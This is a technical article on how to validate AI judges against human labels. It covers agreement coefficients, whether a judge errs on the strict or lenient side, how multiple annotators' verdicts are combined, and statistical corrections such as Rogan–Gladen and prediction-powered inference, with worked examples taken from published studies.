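The running table has 2,000 verdicts, of which 132 are flags. Two verdicts drawn from that pool without replacement would differ with probability 0.1234. The observed disagreement is 0.1000, so alpha is 1 − 0.1000 / 0.1234 = 0.19. Scott's pi is calculated the same way, except that the verdicts are drawn with replacement. With two raters and two possible verdicts, alpha exceeds pi by (1 − pi) / 2n, where n is the number of items. The difference here is 0.0004.

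*Tiny Moves* (2026), which validates an AI judge against two experts, uses Krippendorff's alpha because it extends to more than two raters and because others have recommended it over kappa. Alpha also allows for missing verdicts and graded scores. With one judge, one human reference and no missing verdicts, these advantages disappear and alpha is almost exactly equal to Scott's pi. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists alpha's main drawback as its failure to separate systematic bias from random error.

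### Why these coefficients do not measure bias

The average flag rate p equals (1 + PI) / 2, where PI is the prevalence index. Substituting this into the definition of AC1 gives

AC1 = (2p_o − 1 + PI²) / (1 + PI²)

The formulas for Scott's pi and Gwet's AC1 differ only in the sign before each PI² (the squared prevalence index), which is minus in pi and plus in AC1. Krippendorff's alpha almost equals pi, and PABAK does not contain PI. Of these statistics, only kappa contains the bias index, BI, and because BI is squared, kappa does not show whether a judge is strict or lenient.

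AC1 and PABAK avoid the second paradox because they have no bias term. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's two tables with 60% agreement, where one-sided disagreements raise kappa, PABAK stays at 0.20 and AC1 at 0.23. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another coefficient, the B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the raters' totals. It is 0.90 for the judge in the running example, but 0.98 for a judge that passes everything.

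AC1 can be higher for a judge that misses every failure than for one that catches them all. At a base rate of 10% and a raw agreement of 90%, a judge whose only errors are strict ones (flagging outputs that should pass) has a kappa of 0.62 and an AC1 of 0.87. A judge that never flags has a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.89, because AC1 estimates less chance agreement when flags are rarer.

Researchers can keep an agreement statistic from hiding serious errors by reporting those errors separately. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to evaluate language models that select papers for literature reviews, and also counts the relevant papers that each model excludes.

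### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Two other statistics treat the human reference as correct and combine the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85

Youden's J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70

Balanced accuracy and Youden's J do not change with the base rate if the judge's error rates stay the same. They rank judges identically, because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

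Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that evaluators should choose judges this way. Evaluators usually use a judge to compare how often different models produce a bad output, and the difference that a judge reports between two models is J times the true difference. The judge in the running example would report a 10-point gap as 7 points. Collot and colleagues reject kappa, pi and alpha because those statistics measure consistency between raters, while a judge needs to be accurate against known labels.

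One of their examples has two judges and 1,000 outputs, of which 83 are violations:

| | Strict errors | Lenient errors | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 133 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 69 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

Collot and colleagues consider Judge A the better choice. They do not report kappa or AC1, but both can be calculated from the counts. Judge A preserves more of the true difference between models, but it flags 19.6% of outputs against 11.6% for Judge B, and its higher flag rate has more sampling noise. Dividing J by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for Judge A and 1.53 for Judge B, so the two would need almost the same number of outputs to tell two similar models apart. If only 2% of outputs were violations, Judge B would have a slight advantage.

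Their simulation supports balanced accuracy more broadly. Across 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked five models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the average of positive and negative agreement, 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1. The simulation did not test kappa or phi. It drew the judges' sensitivities and false-alarm rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance, unlike a realistic shortlist.

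Balanced accuracy is also imprecise when failures are rare. The running judge's sensitivity is estimated from 20 bad outputs, so its 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.94. One more lenient error would lower J by 0.05, the same drop that 49 more strict errors would cause.

J does not show the direction of a judge's errors either. Im gave two judges the policy document and compared their verdicts with the human labels. People thought that the agent had wrongly changed a customer's data, or wrongly left it alone, in 53 conversations, and they found no fault in 55 others:

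| Judge | Flagged, of 53 faulty | Flagged, of 55 faultless | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 | 0 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 40 | 0.23 |

J is the difference between the rates at which a judge flags faulty and faultless conversations. It is low for both judges, but GPT-4.1 mini misses nearly every fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol flags most of the faultless conversations. An evaluator needs both rates to see that the judges fail in different ways.

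### Graded scores

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and studies often validate them with the Pearson correlation, r. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding or subtracting a constant leaves it unchanged. Weighted kappa does register such a shift. It gives partial credit for near misses by counting each disagreement in proportion to its size or, in the quadratic version, to the square of its size. The quadratic version equals

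2 × covariance / [variance of judge + variance of human + (difference in means)²]

Suppose people give the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, and a judge always scores one point lower:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.33 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.23 |

The judge never gives the same score as the human, yet the correlation is perfect and the quadratic kappa is in the "substantial" range. Quadratic kappa depends on the square of the difference in mean scores, so a judge that was always one point too generous would get the same correlation and kappa.

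Weighting can therefore make a consistent shift look unimportant. In the geospatial study, whenever the raters disagreed about access to the models, one chose the second level and the other the third. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.912, and the paper calls the differences minor matters of calibration. Weighted kappa would be just as high if the same rater had chosen the higher level in every disagreement.

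Weighted kappa is also low when most scores are the same. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports that weighted kappa and the correlation (r) were lower where one rating dominated, and it relies on AC2, a weighted version of AC1. For a count with well-spread values, linearly weighted kappa was 0.91 and r was 0.86. Like AC1, AC2 has the drawback that a dominant rating raises it.

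A Bland–Altman plot graphs the difference between two raters' scores against their average, so it shows the direction of disagreement, which these coefficients do not. Geijer and colleagues recommend it for continuous scores. In one of their examples, the plot showed that a rater scored too high on low values and too low on high ones, although the rank correlation was 0.94.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 language models as judges in two steps, because a judge's scores can correlate well with people's and still be too harsh. The judges and three people each rated 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. In the first step, 36 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second step measured each judge's average kappa with the three people and compared it with the people's average kappa with each other, which was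 0.801. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed because their kappa was above the human average or within one standard deviation of it.

Han and colleagues illustrate the need for the second step with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Their results contain no such case. The 27 judges that passed are exactly the 27 with the highest correlations, from 0.826 up, and the next judge had 0.823, so a slightly higher correlation threshold would have selected the same judges. Kappa separates judges more clearly at lower correlations, where two judges with correlations of 0.67 have kappas of 0.53 and 0.62. A difference in harshness could explain that gap, but Han and colleagues report correlations, kappas and z-scores for the 54 judges, not average scores, so their results do not show which judges were harsh or lenient.

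## How the choice of human labels decides who looks strict

A judge is called strict when it flags more outputs than the people it is compared with, and people also differ in how readily they flag. In Afrasyab's medical study, GPT-5.5 made 17 lenient errors and 1 strict one when compared with the stricter of two independent clinicians. That clinician passed 52% of the 50 responses and the other passed 70%. The two agreed on 37 responses, for a raw agreement of 0.74 and a kappa of 0.47.

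Those figures are enough to rebuild the table. The clinicians agreed on flagging 13 responses and passing 24. Only the stricter clinician flagged another 11, and only the other clinician flagged the remaining 2. If the stricter clinician were the judge and the other the reference, the strict-to-lenient ratio would be 11 / 2, or 5.5. If they swapped roles, the judge would look lenient. Two equally strict raters would split 13 disagreements at least this unevenly about 2% of the time.

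The judge Grok 4.3 passed 66% of the same responses, which puts it between the two clinicians:

| Reference | Reference flags | Grok's strict errors | Grok's lenient errors | Ratio | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 24 | 2 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Other clinician | 15 | 7 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.45 |

Grok's 50 verdicts are the same in both rows, but it looks lenient against the first clinician and slightly strict against the second. It flagged 17 responses, 7 fewer than the first clinician and 2 more than the second. Neither split between lenient and strict errors is conclusive by itself (exact p-values of 0.07 and 0.77). GPT-5.5 is lenient against both clinicians, with 9 lenient errors and 2 strict ones against the second.

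The clinician who was stricter overall passed 20 of the 42 responses to clinical questions, and the other passed 30. On the 8 responses to administrative or rewriting tasks, the stricter clinician passed 6 and the other passed 5, but eight responses are too few to establish a reversal. Afrasyab doubts that the gap between the clinicians is just error. One may believe that a model should ask for missing information before it advises, and the other may accept conditional safety advice that admits uncertainty.

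### Combining two annotators' verdicts

Most studies merge several people's verdicts into one reference, and the merging rule can make the same judge look strict or lenient. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 outputs and each flags 100. They both flag 40, each flags 60 that the other passes, and they both pass 840. A judge also flags 100: 30 of the 40 that both flagged, 25 from each set of 60 that only one annotator flagged, and 20 of the 840 that both passed.

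| Reference | Reference flags | Strict errors | Lenient errors | Ratio | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either annotator alone | 100 | 45 | 45 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Flag only if both flag | 40 | 70 | 10 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Flag if at least one flags | 160 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Leave out split outputs | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The judge is exactly as strict as each annotator. If the reference counts an output as flagged only when both annotators flagged it, the judge looks seven times as likely to err on the strict side as on the lenient side. If one annotator's flag is enough, it looks four times as likely to err on the lenient side. Leaving out the 120 outputs on which the annotators split gives the best agreement figures, because the judge had to disagree with one of them on every such output, but it also means the judge is tested only on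 the easier cases.

How many flags to require depends on the use. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where a user may want to remove anything that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading. One flag is enough for that. Requiring two makes more sense when a false alarm would be harmful.

The two clinicians both flagged 13 of the 50 responses, and at least one of them flagged 26. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 10, so both judges are more lenient than the reference under either rule. Grok's 17 flags and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 14 fall between 13 and 26. Grok would make 7 or 8 strict errors and 3 or 4 lenient ones if a flag needed both clinicians, and 1 or 2 strict errors and 10 or 11 lenient ones if it needed only one. (The published counts do not settle which.)

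A majority of three falls between these rules, but the third person decides whenever the other two disagree. In this study the third person was Afrasyab, who sided with the stricter clinician on 10 of the 13 responses where the clinicians differed. The published agreement figures also imply that Afrasyab never disagreed with both clinicians at once, so the "consensus" is identical to Afrasyab's verdicts on all 50 responses.

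### Agreement between people as a baseline

When there is no single correct reference, researchers can measure how well people agree with each other and expect the judge to agree with them about as well. The *EUDAIMONIA* benchmark and Han and colleagues' test of 54 judges both did this. In Afrasyab's study, the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.47. Grok's kappas with them were close to that, at 0.55 and 0.45, but GPT-5.5's were only 0.26 and 0.40.

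This baseline depends on which people are compared. Afrasyab and the stricter clinician had a kappa of 0.88, and no judge had a kappa close to that with either of them. The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on 50 responses. The 95% interval for the clinicians' kappa of 0.47 runs from 0.24 to 0.68, which includes GPT-5.5's kappas with both clinicians.

Raw agreement between annotators is a poor baseline when flags are rare, because a judge that passes everything can exceed it. In the constructed example, such a judge agrees with each annotator on 90% of outputs, while the annotators agree with each other on 88% (kappa 0.33).

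Baselines of this kind don't show the direction of disagreement. The annotators' 120 disagreements split 60 to 60, so they cancel out in the flag count. A judge could disagree with each annotator just as often but mostly in one direction, which would make its flag count wrong.

People can also agree because they share a mistake. A judge then meets the baseline by repeating the mistake and falls short by avoiding it. More annotator training does not necessarily help. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* that long discussion before rating can produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

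### When experts disagree on principle

Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Krippendorff's alpha was negative on four of the eight, and lowest, at −0.20, on how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system.

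One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 on that factor and averaged 2.1, while another averaged 3.8. Interviews showed that the two applied different standards. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More practice with the scale would not settle which standard is right.

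A steady difference in strictness explains the negative alpha better than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, which is that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. Their other reliability measure, the intraclass correlation, was slightly positive on this factor (0.087), so the psychiatrists did not generally rank the responses in opposite orders. A large gap between raters' averages can make alpha negative, as it can Scott's pi.

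Across all eight factors, the most lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. This ratio is hard to interpret as strictness because the paper is inconsistent about the two factors that concern harm. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but its analysis treats high harm scores as signs of greater harm.

Averaging the scores does not remove the problem. A judge that gave every response a 3 for its handling of limits would come close to the average of these two psychiatrists, but would be strict by one's standard and lenient by the other's. Jafari and colleagues therefore call aggregation a policy choice. A sample of three psychiatrists trained in the United States is too small and narrow to show how common such splits are, but scores differed more on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where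 mistakes matter most, than on those about ADHD.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the human baseline into a statistical test of whether a judge can replace an annotator. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. For verdicts such as flag and pass, the test has four steps:

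1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who match the judge, and the share who match the person left out.
2. Count the items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and the items on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both. Divide each count by the number of items.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's proportion is above the person's proportion minus a margin, ε, which allows for the judge's lower cost. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
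4. Repeat for every annotator and correct the p-values for multiple testing. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Afrasyab's published counts are sufficient to run this test with the two clinicians and Afrasyab as the three annotators. The remaining two people side with the annotator over the judge on some responses, and with the judge over the annotator on others:

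| Annotator left out | Grok worse / better | Grok's deficit | GPT-5.5 worse / better | GPT-5.5's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 5 / 0 | 0.10 | 8 / 2 | 0.12 |
| Other clinician | 5 / 4 | 0.02 | 8 / 2 | 0.12 |
| Afrasyab | 5 / 0 | 0.10 | 8 / 0 | 0.16 |

With the expert margin of 0.2, Grok wins against all three and GPT-5.5 against none. All of GPT-5.5's deficits are also below 0.2, but 50 responses are too few to rule out a true deficit above the margin. With a margin of 0.15, Grok would win against none either. Similarly, in Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05.

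Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of them. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass on a ninth, SummEval, which contains ratings of summaries. Within a dataset of skin lesion photographs, every model tested passed on features such as the number of colours but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

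The basic test has the same weakness as raw agreement when flags are rare. A judge that passes every output can do worse than an annotator only on outputs that the annotator flags. If people flag 2% of outputs, the judge trails by at most 0.02, which is well inside every suggested margin, so it would normally pass the test. Calderon and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in SummEval, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral, the only model that gave it nearly as often, matched or beat the omitted annotator on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's across the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

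Careless annotators make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the annotators agreed with each other. The test also needs the same people to label the same items, but many datasets weren't labeled that way. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than agreement among the humans alone. About 100 items were often enough, and language models passed in about half of the comparisons on real data.

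### Rating indeterminacy

Both tests use a single verdict from each person, but a person may think either verdict is reasonable. In one of Afrasyab's examples, the user's message broke off mid-word. Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed this out, guessed the rest of the question and gave a firm answer. GPT-5.5 flagged the response for overconfidence, though Afrasyab notes that a clinician might have accepted it.

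Rating indeterminacy, Guerdan and colleagues' term for cases where more than one verdict is reasonable, can make a judge look strict. Suppose that people and a judge agree on 900 of 1,000 outputs and all of them consider both verdicts reasonable on the other 100. If the people pass those 100 when they have to choose and the judge flags them, the judge is counted as making 100 strict errors and no lenient ones, even though it agrees with the people about which verdicts are reasonable for every output.

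Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices do not reveal how many raters would have accepted both verdicts, unless the instructions cover such cases. Their first recommendation is therefore to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that is impossible, they propose another procedure:

1. Ask people to select every verdict that could reasonably apply to an output, and give the judge the same instruction.
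2. For each output, calculate the share of people who included "flag" and the share who included "pass". The two can add up to more than 1.
3. Run the judge several times on each output and calculate the same two shares. Guerdan and colleagues ran each judge ten times.
4. Average the squared differences between the human and judge shares over all outputs, and prefer the judge with the lowest result.

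Whoever uses the judge decides how to treat outputs for which both verdicts are reasonable. A moderator might remove an output if 30% of raters included "flag" among the reasonable verdicts, while another user might require 70%.

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, conventional validation, in which human raters choose a single label, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When the researchers allowed for items where more than one label could be correct, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions to allow or remove content were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

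That figure depends on an assumption, because the datasets contained only people's single choices. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the missing selections by varying the probability that someone who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range from the models' behaviour. When models judged the fluency of summaries, this probability ran from 0.10 for one model to 0.53 for another. The experiment shows how far rankings could change if people vary as much as models do, but it did not measure how much people actually vary.

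The benefit was small when the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, provided that the conventional method used the full spread of people's single choices and not just the majority verdict. Above that range, the new procedure chose clearly better judges. It worked almost as well when only 100 outputs had both kinds of rating, so an evaluator who already has single verdicts can check a small sample before relabelling everything. Those 100 outputs can also help explain why a judge looks strict. If the judge includes "flag" about as often as people do when several verdicts are allowed, but chooses it more often when only one is allowed, the difference lies in how it resolves doubtful cases.

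## How a strict or lenient judge changes evaluation scores

Evaluation reports usually give the share of outputs that the judge flagged. The judge in the running example flags 11.2% of outputs, although people flag only 2% of the same outputs. A larger evaluation would not bring the figure closer to 2%, because the judge would still flag about 11% of the outputs.

### The expected score

The judge's flags fall on bad outputs that it catches and on good outputs that it flags by mistake. If people flag a share θ of the outputs, then on average

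judge's flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For the running judge, that is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.098 = 0.112. Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line whose slope is Youden's J:

judge's flag rate = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

The running judge would report a failure rate of 9.8% for a model that never fails and 80% for one that always does. The reported and true rates match where strict and lenient errors are equally numerous:

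θ = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)] = 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.200) = 0.33

This judge overstates a model's failure rate when the true rate is below 33% and understates it when the true rate is above 33%. For example, it would report a 66% failure rate for a model that fails 80% of the time. At a true rate of 33%, the reported rate would be correct, but the judge would still give the wrong verdict on 13% of outputs.

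*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) describes the same pattern for accuracy scores. In its example, a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%.

### Judges that rarely flag

Many real judges are too lenient, unlike the judge in the running example. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback of all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but flagged less than 25% of the invalid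 feedback.

A lenient judge exactly at those two limits would agree with the experts on 91% of items, with a kappa of 0.24, and would report a failure rate of 5.6% when the true rate is 7.5%. The judge in the running example has almost the same agreement (90%) and kappa (0.22), but it reports a failure rate of 11.2% when the true rate is 2%.

The lenient judge's J is only 0.21, so it hides most of the difference between models. The experts found 4.6% of Claude Opus 3's feedback invalid and 13.5% of GPT-4's. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, it would report 5.0% and 6.8%, which keeps the models in the right order but shrinks the gap from 8.9 points to 1.9.

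A judge with a higher J can still give a less accurate failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback of any judge, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its J is 0.37, and it would report a failure rate of about 19% when the true rate is 7.5%. The largest error by any single judge in the study also came from strictness. That judge rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback as valid, while the experts rated 92.8% as valid.

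### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Because the expected score is a straight line, an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the judge's flag rate, p, to the true one:

corrected rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave this adjustment for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where the share of positive results is a bad estimate of the share of people who have the disease.

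On the running table, the correction gives (0.112 − 0.098) / 0.702 = 0.02, which matches the failure rate from the human labels. This match is not evidence that the correction works, because the formula always returns the base rate of the sample used to estimate the error rates. The correction is useful for outputs that nobody has labelled. If the judge flags 1,500 of 10,000 outputs from another model and its error rates are unchanged, the corrected failure rate is (0.150 − 0.098) / 0.702 = 7.4%, about half the judge's 15%.

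The uncertainty of this estimate has three sources, which Lee and colleagues combine in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has read, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-passed and human-flagged outputs in the validation sample. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 980 and m₁ = 20, the 95% interval is 4.2% to 10.6%. Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples gives 4.6% to 11.4%. The 10,000 judged outputs contribute only a tenth of the variance, so having the judge read a million would narrow the interval by just 5%. A third of the variance comes from the sensitivity, which is estimated from the 20 human-flagged outputs.

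Dividing by J makes a weak judge hard to correct, because a small J magnifies errors in the flag rate. If the running judge's measured flag rate is off by one point, the corrected rate is off by 1.4 points. For the lenient NUS judge, with a J of 0.21, it would be off by nearly 5. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, J is zero and the judge flags good and bad outputs equally often, so the flag rate contains no information about the failure rate. Errors in the measured rates can also push the corrected rate below 0% or above 100%. If the running judge flagged 8% of a new set, the formula would give −2.6%, which an evaluator would have to report as zero.

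Evaluators should therefore check whether the judge adds anything to the human labels they already have. Suppose the 10,000 new outputs come from the model in the running table, which fails 2% of the time. The corrected score has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, about three times the 0.44 points from estimating the same failure rate with the 1,000 human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than people labelling a random sample of the same size. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85% on both. Even at 90%, it does better only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. By the same condition, the judge in the running example would do better only if the true rate were between about 37% and 48%.

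They also tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None met the condition in comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

The human labels and the judge's verdicts need not compete, because an evaluator can combine them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts the judge's average excess on the labelled ones:

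PPI estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled outputs − (judge's rate − human rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose people label 1,000 random outputs from one model, with the results in the running table, and the judge alone flags 12% of 10,000 more. The PPI estimate is 12.0% − (11.2% − 2.0%) = 2.8%.

A refinement, PPI++, controls how far the judge can move the estimate away from the human rate:

PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

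With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The method picks the λ that gives the smallest variance, here about 0.13, so the estimate is 2.0% + 0.13 × 0.8% = 2.1%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of each method, from which the standard errors below follow:

| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error (points) |
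|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | 0.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| PPI | 2.8% | 1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 2.0% | 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 2.1% | 0.42 |

Using the judge's verdicts alone gives the smallest standard error but by far the worst estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be when there are two possible verdicts and the labelled outputs are a random subset.

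Even so, PPI++ barely improves on the human labels here. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that the gain in sample efficiency cannot exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. When there are two possible verdicts, ρ is phi, which is 0.31 in the running table, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge are as informative as at most about 1,110 human labels alone. If people flagged half of the outputs, the same judge would have a phi of 0.71 and could nearly double the effective number of human labels. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a related result that correction cannot save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

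PPI also requires the labelled outputs to resemble the unlabelled ones. Suppose the evaluator had added failures to the validation sample until it held 500 bad outputs and 500 good ones. The judge would flag 44.9% of that sample and people would flag 50%, so the judge would look lenient and PPI would raise its 11.2% to 16.3%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 2%, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the validation sample, and these do not depend on the mix of good and bad outputs.

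Lee and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. They held the true accuracy of the evaluated outputs at 50% and varied accuracy in the validation sample from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. Their case for this older correction therefore depends on the judge's error rates being the same in both samples.

### Tests of the corrections

In Lee and colleagues' main simulation, the judge scored 1,000 answers and people labelled 200 more. Across 21 levels of true accuracy, the 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels near the point where the judge's errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

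They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often each of six models beats its opponents. They corrected the scores with a random 10% of the votes, compared the results with the other 90%, and repeated this 100 times. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the correction moved the average estimate for all six models closer to the win rate from human votes. However, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, while the win rates of Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5-3B were only 6 points apart.

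Noise on that scale affects rankings. Lee and colleagues counted how often the estimates put all six models in the human order:

| Judge | Share of votes used for correction | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction improved the rankings from the two judges whose raw rankings were usually wrong. It made GPT-4.1's ranking, which was usually right without correction, less accurate until the researchers used four times as many human votes.

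The NUS study used the expected-score formula differently. Jain and colleagues estimated 42 unknowns: the quality of each of the 14 models and two error rates for each of the 14 judges. They fitted these to 196 observed pass rates, one for each pairing of judge and model, with a penalty for departing from values established by human labels. Without human labels, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model, the method matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five, the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

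The best voting rule, which marked feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges flagged it, had a largest error of 2.8 points. A simple majority had a largest error of 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing verdicts. Voting can't catch all the invalid feedback, because all 14 judges passed more than a quarter of it. Comparing the best rule's 2.8 with the regression's 1.2 probably overstates the regression's advantage. The researchers fitted the regression to five of the six labelled models and tested it on the remaining one each time, so 1.2 is an average of six separate errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six.

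### Error rates that differ between models

The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Collot and colleagues also rely on it when they recommend choosing judges by J. If the error rates differ between models, the judge can rank the models in the wrong order instead of only shrinking the gap between their scores.

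Suppose that model A fails 2% of the time and model B 4%, and that the judge catches 80% of each model's failures. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of A's good outputs but only 6% of B's, perhaps because it penalizes A's style, the reported failure rates are 11.4% for A and 9.0% for B, so the better model looks worse. When failures are this rare, a gap of 1.5 points between the two false-alarm rates would cancel the real difference.

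Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates cannot fix their order, because it applies the same linear function to both. It also divides the difference between them by J, so with the running judge's error rates, A's false deficit of 2.4 points would become 3.5.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multi-subject benchmark. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at grading it. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. The estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, were:

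| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Raw scores and the shared correction both wrongly put Qwen ahead of Gemma, with intervals that excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately removed this false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large was very wide, from −63.5 to +52.8. Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead, and it overstated the lead. With a J this low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled answers, so the overstatement probably arose because Gemma did unusually well on those.

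On mathematics, the two models were 0.3 points apart, and the data did not rule out equal error rates. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates still showed Qwen ahead by 8.9 and 5.7 points. When models are nearly tied, sharing error rates can therefore be misleading even if a test finds no difference between the rates.

### Rankings that depend on the judge

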